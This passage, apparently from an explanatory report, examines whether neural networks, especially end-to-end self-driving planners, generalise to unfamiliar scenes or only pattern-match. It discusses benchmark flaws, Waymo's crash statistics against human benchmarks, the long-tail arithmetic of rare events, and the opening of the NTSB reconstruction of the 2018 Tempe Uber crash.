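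The lookup reading fits the generators trained on little data quite literally. It can't explain the last result, because the two networks had no stored portraits in common. They must have learned something about faces, or about pictures in general, and either set was large enough to learn it from. The experiment also shows that the same network design can copy or generalise, depending on how much data it is trained on.

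Kadkhodaie and colleagues traced part of this success to the networks' built-in biases. The networks broke each picture down into wave-like patterns that followed its outlines and smooth areas, which suits photographs well. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, the networks did much worse at removing noise, although the scrambled pictures contained the same information. On simple pictures of discs, which can vary in only five ways, the networks kept some unnecessary wave patterns and fell short of the best possible result.

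Two networks can agree and both be wrong, because they can share blind spots. Both generators were trained on portraits from one collection. Two stop-sign recognisers trained on separate photographs of Californian summers might likewise agree almost perfectly and make the same mistakes in a Norwegian winter.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) connects this work with the research on dials. It describes an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers. In the simplest version, with one picture per number, the network converted the pictures into repeating features and combined them with the same kind of angle formulas.

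### Fractured understanding

Freeborn offers a general account of these mixed findings. By his definition, a system understands a property of its subject if it contains a model that follows real regularities and uses that model to make reliable predictions. He thinks deep-learning systems often meet this standard. But his fractured-understanding hypothesis holds that their knowledge usually consists of many locally reliable pieces, rarely unified by a few general principles, and that these pieces often use terms that don't match the natural way to describe the subject.

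One of Freeborn's own experiments uses Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A network trained to predict the planet's position in the sky from the date learned the repeating pattern of its movements, but contained nothing that corresponds to an orbit. Freeborn then built an elliptical path around the Sun into a second version, which had to find only the path's measurements. Its estimate of the Martian year was 687.05 days, close to the modern figure of 687, and its estimate of how far the orbit departs from a circle was also close. The second version had the more unified model, but largely because Freeborn had supplied Kepler's main idea.

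He also cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules rather than memorised answers or the full method. He suggests that such collections are common because training rewards low error on the training data, which a network can usually achieve more easily with many local solutions than with one general solution.

The hypothesis implies that success on one kind of unseen input is weak evidence of success on another. In a unified model, the same rule produces all the answers, so a right answer to one sum supports the others. In a patchwork, a recogniser could handle signs partly covered by snow because it has learned good features for half-hidden outlines, yet fail on a hand-held sign because it has learned nothing useful about who is holding it. A small change to an input could also move it from a reliable piece of the patchwork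 to an unreliable one. The system may therefore fail on inputs that seem easy to a person, even within the range of its training data.

The patchwork hypothesis goes further than the interpolation reading, which ties reliability to how close an input is to the training data. But it is hard to test, because nearly any mix of successes and failures fits a patchwork if nobody has said in advance where the pieces end. Freeborn's examples also include the modular-addition network, which ended up with a single rule, so patchwork is at most a tendency. The hypothesis becomes useful for prediction when researchers can identify the pieces in a particular network and the inputs they don't cover.

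### How far these findings extend

The best-understood networks are very small. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with a neat solution, which makes them more likely to find one. Their results show that networks can learn rules and internal models, but are poor evidence of how often networks do so.

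None of these studies examined a deployed driving system. In the addition and Othello experiments, researchers knew the correct rule and could check the network against it. A driving system has to interpret video of a changing scene, and nobody has an equivalent rule for telling a road worker who is directing traffic from one who is carrying a sign back to a van. A probe might show that a car's network represents the worker's raised hand, and editing that representation might show whether the car's braking depends on it, but engineers would first have to think of looking for the hand.

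## Driving experiments and simulation

In a driving system, perception works out what is around the car, prediction estimates how everything will move, and planning chooses a path and a speed. An input the system has never seen can cause an error in any of the three. Suppose a road worker with a stop sign is standing in the car's lane. Perception may miss the sign. If it detects the sign, prediction may still treat the worker as a pedestrian about to cross. Even if both are right, the worker may be waving cars onto the wrong side of the road, and the planner may never have had to choose such a path.

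In a modular system, separate programs do these jobs, and each passes the next a short description of the scene, such as a list of boxes labelled "car" or "pedestrian". Something that fits no label may be missing from the list, and the planner then can't plan around it. An end-to-end network doesn't depend on such a list, so details without a label can still affect the path. Many research designs combine the two approaches. UniAD and VAD, two planners that appear in several of the experiments below, have stages for perception and prediction, but these are trained together for the final plan.

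The drawback is that engineers find it harder to tell what caused a mistake. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, but rejects a pure end-to-end network as too opaque. Waymo checks each planned path with separate software.

### The copying problem

Most end-to-end planners learn by imitation, from recordings that pair the car's sensor data with the human driver's next action. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use an imagined car to explain how this can go wrong. The car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. If the engineers mask the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, so it drives better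 even though it has less information.

A network can make the same mistake without a dashboard light, because the car's recent motion also reveals what the driver was just doing. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, and the driver starts or stops braking once every ten seconds. The rule "do whatever the car was doing a tenth of a second ago" is right for 99 frames in 100 and wrong only when the driver reacts to something. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

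De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra input was better at predicting an expert's moves in new recordings but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in the driving game Grand Theft Auto V, in which networks of the same design learned with or without a record of the car's past path.

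| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures varied a lot between runs, but all three measures of actual driving got worse when the network was given the past path. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes this problem as common, and tries to correct it by training networks with records of where people looked.

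Copying is a shortcut, like relying on grass to recognise cows, but here the network's own driving causes the distribution shift. In the recordings, a human driver always starts to brake in time. When the network drives, nobody else starts to brake, so the cue it learned to depend on is missing.

### Driving with the cameras off

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how well a planner could match a human driver's path without camera images. They used nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, and measured the distance between each planned position and the human driver's position over the next three seconds. A small network called Ego-MLP, which received only the car's speed, acceleration and turning, plus an instruction such as "turn left", had an average error of 0.35 metres. VAD and UniAD,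 which also received camera images, had average errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres.

When VAD received blank pictures, it could no longer detect anything, but its planning error rose only to 0.46 metres. The error rose to 3.19 metres when the pictures were restored and the speed reading was halved. These results show that VAD was planning mostly from its own speed.

The recordings made this easy, since nearly three-quarters of them show the car driving straight ahead. But Li and colleagues found that Ego-MLP's planned paths crossed the edge of the road more often (2.9%) than those of VAD (2.5%) and UniAD (1.6%), so the cameras helped in a way that the usual error measure hardly reflected.

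### Recorded and reactive tests

An open-loop test, which replays recorded driving, cannot adequately penalize a planner for copying its speed reading. If a child runs into the road and the planner fails to brake, the test still gives it the next recorded frame a tenth of a second later, in which the human driver has already begun to slow down. Copying the speed reading now gives the right answer, so the test counts only one slightly wrong frame. In a closed-loop, or reactive, simulation, the planner controls the car, so the speed reading stays high, the planner keeps copying it, and the car hits the child.

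*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven planners on replayed drives and in reactive simulation. UniAD had the smallest error on replayed drives but the second-worst score in simulation. Overall, the two rankings were only weakly related. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the data in its table give about −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better simulation scores. With only seven planners, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship.

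A replay test works better if it checks a plan for safety instead of comparing it with one human's path. NAVSIM, a widely used test of this kind, takes a four-second plan and calculates

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}$$

$N$ falls to zero if the plan causes a collision, and $D$ does if it leaves the road. The other terms reward keeping a safe time gap ($T$), comfort ($C$) and progress ($P$). For the eight planners with results on both tests, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the reactive one. The correlation is strong, but the sample is small and was assembled from other papers. *Lao Siji* (2026), however, argues that NAVSIM scores close to a human's only weakly reflect reactive driving ability.

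*Bench2Drive* (Jia, 2024) introduced what has become the standard reactive test for end-to-end planners. It runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. Each route's score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A planner that finishes the route but hits a car (a penalty of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 42 out of 100. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD averaged 45.8 and completed 16% of the routes without an offence. The best recent planner in their list, SparseDriveV2, averaged 89.2 and completed 70%. Critics who judged end-to-end driving by the early scores would have badly underestimated it. However, developers can train on simulated drives that cover the same 44 kinds of situation, so most of this progress is on new examples of familiar kinds.

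AD-MLP, which plans only from the car's own motion and had done very well on nuScenes, scores 18.05 on Bench2Drive's leaderboard, compared with 42.35 for VAD. One would expect this result if reactive tests expose copying, but AD-MLP also did badly on replayed recordings from the same simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reactive testing.

Reactive tests also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller, which turns a planned path into steering, often ignored the plan and steered towards the next point on the route. On ten routes, UniAD scored 53.4 with this route-based steering and 19.8 without it, while VAD's score barely changed. A car with no sensors that drove at a constant five metres per second towards each route point scored 48.6. A planner could therefore get a respectable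 score on those routes with almost no ability to respond to traffic. The team also found that the test's comfort score mainly measured how long a car stood still.

These faults are in the test, but the copying problem comes from the training, and developers can reduce it by changing what they reward. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that chooses the car's speed by predicted safety instead of by imitation. On Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes, it raised UniAD's score from 14 to 55 and VAD's from 19 to 68. UniAD's score for emergency braking rose by 47 points. The controller's tendency to take over the steering probably doesn't explain the better braking. *DriveZero* (2026) goes further and trains a planner by trial and error in a world that reacts to its actions, so it learns from the situations those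 actions create.

### Rare events

Waymo's researchers built a test, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from rare events that the company's cars had recorded. Hand-written rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles from 6.4 million miles of recordings. People then rejected about 70% of these, leaving 0.03% of the total. The events include animals in the road, cyclists losing control and a falling scooter. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles, so these events are unusual but well within an ordinary driver's experience.

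The dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with 1,505 of them reserved for testing. Trained raters gave three possible paths in each scene a mark out of ten. A planner gets a path's full mark if its own plan is close enough to that path, and less if it strays:

$$\text{mark} = s \times 0.1^{\max(r - 1,\; 0)}$$

Here $s$ is the raters' mark for a path and $r$ is the planner's distance from that path divided by the distance allowed. If the raters gave a path 10 and the plan is 20% farther from it than allowed, the plan gets 6.3. The planner's final score is the highest it gets from any of the three paths, with a minimum of 4.

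Outside teams that published details of their methods scored between 7.5 and 8.0. When Xu and colleagues gave a baseline model extra training on rare events, its score on a similar internal test rose only from 7.14 to 7.22. Using several cameras to see more of the surroundings added another 0.08. Such small gains are hard to interpret because the minimum score of 4 compresses the scale and an ordinary plan may be acceptable in many unusual scenes. The test also scores a single plan against a recording, so it can't show whether a car would recover from a bad start. Some cities appear only in the test clips, but the training and test clips come from the same collection of event types.

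### New streets, cities and countries

A planner can also do well on a test because it remembers the place. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes were within four metres of a training scene. They redivided the data so that training and test areas no longer overlapped, then compared planners trained on the old and new divisions. They tested all the planners on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which had been in any planner's training data.

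| Planner | Training drives near most test scenes | No training drives near test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 |

Complete failures, with a score of zero, roughly doubled for the first two planners. Scores fell mostly at places that a training drive in the old division had also passed. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. When trained on the old division, it could also draw the road outside its cameras' view almost as accurately as the road inside it, which is strong evidence that it had memorized the roads.

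The lookup reading is partly right, since the planners had stored something about particular streets. But it explains only a few points, because the planners kept most of their scores on streets they had never seen. Remembering streets isn't necessarily a fault in a working taxi, and Waymo gives its cars detailed maps for this purpose, though it skews a test meant to predict how a system will drive somewhere new.

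Planners' scores fall further in a city they weren't trained on. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which can't recognise a place, lost 3.3 points. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no drop for DrivoR in the same situation, and concluded that memory was unlikely to explain good planning. They used artificially redrawn scenes and a different planner, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

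Some researchers have trained planners in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where people drive on the left. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner's average error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the planner adjust itself during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy. *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of only 0.54 metres for the same type of planner and the same move, so the figures depend heavily on the set-up. These are also replay results, so they have the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found.

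The interpolation reading predicts these losses, but they don't have to be permanent. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a policy moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh did substantially better after practising in simulation, without any examples of local people driving.

### Altered road signs

Researchers have shown repeatedly that a few stickers or painted patches can make a recogniser mistake a stop sign for something else, even when a person could easily read it. Most of these demonstrations used research networks, and the attacker often had full access to them. Some systems in commercial cars have also misread altered signs, but attacks that worked well in the laboratory have often failed on these cars. One likely reason is that a commercial system may keep a sign in memory once it has detected it, so an attack has to work the whole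 time the car is approaching the sign.

These attacks support the surface-cue reading, because they change the recogniser's output without changing the sign's meaning. But they are weak evidence about ordinary rare events, because an attacker searches for the most damaging change, whereas snow and graffiti aren't placed to fool the recogniser.

### Generated scenes and reasoning in words

Recording real driving is an inefficient way to find rare events. According to Tech Brew, Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data her fleet collects is helpful. Developers therefore create artificial scenes, such as dangerous weather and broken traffic lights. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes for its simulator. Waymo argues that reactive simulation lets it find and test some of the rarest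 events before its cars encounter them on the road. It reports having driven tens of billions of miles in simulation.

That is a reasonable argument, but the number of simulated miles doesn't show how much the generated scenes improve driving. A better test would compare two copies of a planner, one trained with the generated scenes and one without, on real events that neither has encountered. *CityGen* (2026) describes such a comparison: planners are trained on recordings from Singapore, with or without generated images, and then tested on real scenes from Boston.

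Other developers want the car to reason about a strange scene in words before it plans. Tech Brew mentions Alpamayo, a set of driving models, simulation tools and data that Nvidia announced in January 2026, as one example. Nvidia has a financial interest in this approach because it sells the hardware that runs such models.

Results from other reasoning models are mixed. On Waymo's rare-event test, three models that wrote out their reasoning scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, while three planners of other designs scored 7.54, 7.72 and 7.78. The top model, Poutine, was also trained with the test's scoring formula as its reward, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that writing out its reasoning helped. On Bench2Drive, SimLingo, which combines written reasoning with driving, scored 86.0, a little below SparseDriveV2's 89.2. Reasoning models can clearly compete with the others, but neither test isolates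 the effect of the reasoning. To measure that effect, developers would have to train the same model with and without reasoning.

A model may also write a sensible explanation but choose a path based on something else, such as the car's current speed. Researchers could check for this by changing the speed reading while keeping the scene the same, as Li and colleagues did with VAD.

A more basic limit of simulation is that a car can fail only in scenes the simulator produces. In a hand-built simulator, the builders decide which events are possible. A generator can combine familiar things in new ways, and its users can request events that no car has recorded, but someone still has to think of those events. Gill Pratt made the same complaint about training data. Simulated people may also behave too predictably. If every simulated driver gives way when the car edges forward, the planner may learn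 that edging forward is safe.

As with test photographs, a perfect record on a million generated scenes shows only that the car is unlikely to fail often on scenes from the same generator. If the generator never produces a road worker who has lost her sign and is stopping traffic with a folded jacket, the result gives no information about how the car would respond to her. Cars on public roads encounter such people at the rate they occur in real traffic.

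## What crash statistics from driverless fleets show

Crash counts mean little without knowing how far the cars have driven. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, is the only driverless fleet operator whose published mileage data is good enough to calculate useful crash rates.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Both counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

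| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are three for the driverless cars and 58 for human drivers.

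Waymo's 95% confidence intervals treat crashes as random, independent events. Applying the same method, and treating the human rate as exact, gives a reduction in injury crashes of between 79% and 85%. For the most serious crashes, the range is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. In October 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is 1,023 minus 182. Because it would be lower if the benchmark were too high, "at least" is unjustified.

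Raw crash counts would be even more misleading. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because its fleet was driving so much more, even though its crash rate per mile fell.

### The human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, using a method they had published in a peer-reviewed journal. In that paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), they applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo, the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

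The researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways, because Waymo had driven little on them, and vehicles other than passenger vehicles. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record is like the record of one of those drivers. Per million miles driven in the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the first number would make it look much worse than it is.

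The researchers then make two adjustments. They raise the human injury crash rate by about 47%, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

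In San Francisco, the result can depend heavily on how the human benchmark is calculated. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, calculated 1.27 for human drivers in the San Francisco urban area. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, correcting for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the two groups' figures. In San Francisco, the correction raises 1.27 only to about 1.9, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the densest districts. Using 1.9 as the benchmark would cut Waymo's reduction in the city from 90% to about 64%. That would understate the reduction, because Waymo does drive in those districts, but the exact size of the reduction is clearly less certain than whether there is one.

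The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it represents drivers as a whole rather than careful ones. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. But it has worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare its cars with people driving newer cars. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, almost the same as the 92% reduction against all drivers.

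### An independent check

The IIHS figures come from a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*. Companies have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, and in about 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. The IIHS team read the description of every driverless-vehicle incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They counted doubtful cases against the companies.

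The team judged that 64 of Waymo's crashes in about 50 million driverless miles met this standard. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, and the team still relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the crash descriptions. But people outside the company, using a different method, also found a large reduction.

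Results for individual cities and crash types are less certain because they are based on few crashes. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only about two crashes there. Its rate for crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later figures, which cover a much greater distance, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

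Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better because they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 vehicles. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%.

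IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale" the cars are safer than human drivers. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, said in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) that the consistency of the results across cities supports them. But Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Crash rates also omit harm done without a collision, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

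### Other fleets

No comparison of this quality exists for any other company. Teoh and colleagues found that other driverless operators publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. They counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that people would probably have reported, against Waymo's 64, but nobody can compare the two companies' crash rates without Cruise's mileage.

A low crash rate over Tesla's ten billion supervised miles could mean that the software drives well or that the people supervising it catch its mistakes. The rate therefore doesn't show how safely the software would drive alone. Customers also choose when to switch the system on, so a fair comparison would need human driving on the same roads in the same conditions. It would also need a record of how often drivers took over to prevent a crash.

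Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA. If a fleet's intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than its crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. The paper's results on intersection crashes agree with those of Kusano and colleagues. But a fleet with a reassuring mix could still have far too many crashes.

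### The long tail in numbers

A fleet can have a good average crash rate and still keep meeting things it has never seen. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens about once in 100 million miles. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once in 10,000 years, but would meet some rare event about once a year.

If the events are independent, the share of kinds that a fleet has never met after $m$ miles is

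$$e^{-m/100{,}000{,}000}$$

After 200 million miles, the fleet has met each kind of event twice on average, but it has met some kinds four or five times and others not at all. By the formula, it has never met 13.5% of them, or about 1,350 kinds, so it still meets a new one about every 74,000 miles. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, and at that pace a fleet would meet about 54 new kinds each week.

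These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on assuming that all the kinds are equally rare. If there were instead a million kinds, each happening once in ten billion miles, the fleet would still meet a rare event every 10,000 miles, but it would keep meeting new kinds for far longer.

| Miles driven so far | Miles between new kinds, if there are 10,000 | Miles between new kinds, if there are a million |
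|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 74,000 | 10,200 |
| 500 million | 1.5 million | 10,500 |
| 1 billion | 220 million | 11,100 |

If there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, collecting more data solves the problem within a few years, but if there are a million, five times as much driving makes almost no difference. Engineers can't tell which is the case by counting rare events. They would have to record how often an event is the first of its kind, using a consistent definition of a kind.

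The arithmetic also doesn't account for whether new events matter. Most are probably harmless, like an odd hat on a pedestrian, and a system may respond well to an event it has never encountered. Encountering an event once doesn't guarantee that the system will handle the next one of its kind properly. New kinds of events also keep appearing because streets change.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, believes the real tail is closer to the second case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares training data to the results of a million lottery tickets, which almost certainly don't include the grand prize, the result that matters most. He thinks companies are at least a decade away from catching enough rare events to make the remaining risk acceptable, if they can do it at all.

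Much of the difficulty, in his account, comes from new combinations of familiar things. For example, a person may rest a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, or a road worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop at the ordinary sign and continue when the way is clear, but it has to wait for the road worker to turn the other sign around. A system could have trained on thousands of people, poles and signs without learning this difference.

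Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or too rare in it, whether or not people would find it unusual. He adds that, unless equipment has failed, every mistake by a driving system is by definition an edge case. This is useful advice for a company tempted to excuse a mistake as a freak event. But it can't be tested as a claim about how the systems fail, because even a mistake on an ordinary street would count as proof that the data had too few such streets.

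### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet has trouble measuring them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. If a fleet's true rate is $r$ deaths per mile, its chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is

$$e^{-rm}$$

A fleet with the 2022 national death rate would have a 5% chance of driving about 224 million miles without a death. A fleet therefore has to drive that far without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is safer than the national average. Against a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, it needs 272 million miles. If the fleet has one death, the distance needed at the 2022 rate rises to about 354 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its death rate is less than a tenth of the 2022 rate, a fleet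 would have to drive 2.2 billion miles without a death, which would take more than ten years at four million miles a week.

The national rate is a rough standard for robotaxis, since it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles studied, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance, and a one-in-three chance of having none.

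Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and groups them with serious injuries. That group contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal. A fleet no better than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so the published total isn't enough to show a lower death rate.

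More miles won't help as much as the formula suggests if the system keeps changing. Waymo combines results from successive versions of its software and hardware, so its early miles come from cars that have since changed. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the programme's overall effect, but it gives less assurance about a recent update.

### What a good record shows about pattern matching

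Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that its service prevents injuries in the places where it runs. It is weaker evidence about how Waymo's neural networks handle unfamiliar scenes, because a lot besides the networks helps keep the crash rate low.

Driverless cars get some of their help from sensors. Besides cameras, they have lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and radar, which still works in heavy rain and fog. Lidar can detect something solid in the lane even if no network recognises the object, but it can't be used to interpret a police officer's wave. Detailed maps also help, although they won't include a road worker who arrived that morning. A car whose map includes a stop sign can stop there when snow covers the sign, so a correct stop doesn't prove that the car recognised it.

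Separate software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says this software also uses AI. It may catch many of the main system's errors, but it could fail in some of the same situations, particularly if the two were trained on similar data.

When a car meets an uncommon situation, it can also request information from a remote worker. Waymo says this is part of why it could expand safely, and that an outside audit found its practice meets industry standards. Koopman calls today's robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human driver. He points out that the arrangement works only if the car requests help when it needs it, the worker understands the scene, there is enough time to act, and the worker makes the right decision. The first condition is especially hard to meet, because a network can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar input without any sign of it in the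 output, like the network that continued the curve of $x^2$ as a straight line. Crash rates don't show how often people rescued the cars from situations the software couldn't handle.

Finally, Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Every driving system has an operational design domain, the places, speeds and weather its makers intend it to work in. Waymo's five areas get hardly any snow, so its record provides no evidence on the snowy stop sign. The crash comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo suspended service in November 2026, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Keeping a car within familiar conditions is sensible engineering, and someone who accepted the interpolation reading would recommend exactly that.

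Even without this help, a low overall crash rate could hide poor handling of strange events. Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 95 of them in ordinary situations, through drink, speed or inattention, and five in strange ones. A robotaxi that had five crashes in ordinary situations and 13 in strange ones over the same distance would have 82% fewer overall, the same reduction as Waymo, but more than twice as many in strange situations. Nothing suggests that Waymo's crashes divide this way, but we can't rule it out from the published figures, because they are sorted by how the vehicles collided and not by how unusual the scene was.

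Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which may have little to do with how well the car recognises what is around it. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions that Teoh and colleagues counted, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Odd braking by the Waymo may sometimes cause it to be hit from behind, but often the other driver made a mistake.

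Waymo responds to doubts about unfamiliar situations by saying that its fleet meets difficult ones all the time. Pedestrians step out from behind parked cars and drivers run red lights, and the company argues that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars handled these situations badly. This is a strong argument against the lookup reading, because no two of these scenes are identical, and a system that needed a nearly identical stored example would crash often. It is weaker against the interpolation reading, because a pedestrian stepping out from behind a car is a new example of a familiar kind of event.

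The crash record does limit how often new kinds of event can lead to injuries. Waymo's cars have an injury crash, from any cause, about once every 1.5 million miles. If they met a wholly new kind of event every 74,000 miles, as in the invented example, at least 19 out of 20 of those meetings must have ended without an injury crash. The true interval is unknown, but the more often the cars meet new kinds of event, the smaller the share that can end in an injury crash. If such events are common on these roads, the cars get through nearly all of them without hurting anyone, perhaps by stopping and asking for help. They could usually end in injury only if they were very rare.

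But a car can make a serious mistake without crashing. If it ignores a road worker's stop sign and nothing is coming the other way, the statistics show only a few more miles without a crash.

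## What investigations of driving failures show

A crash rate doesn't show why the mistakes happened. For some failures, accident investigators or the companies have published an account of what the software did, so we can check whether the critics' explanation fits. If a car failed because it was matching patterns, the situation should have been unlike its training data, and the fault should lie in something the system had learned rather than in a rule an engineer wrote by hand.

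The published accounts do not describe the training data, so the best, though imperfect, guide to how often a situation appeared in training is how often it occurs on the road.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The street was lit, but there was no crosswalk there. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each change in how the software classified her and predicted her path.

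| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
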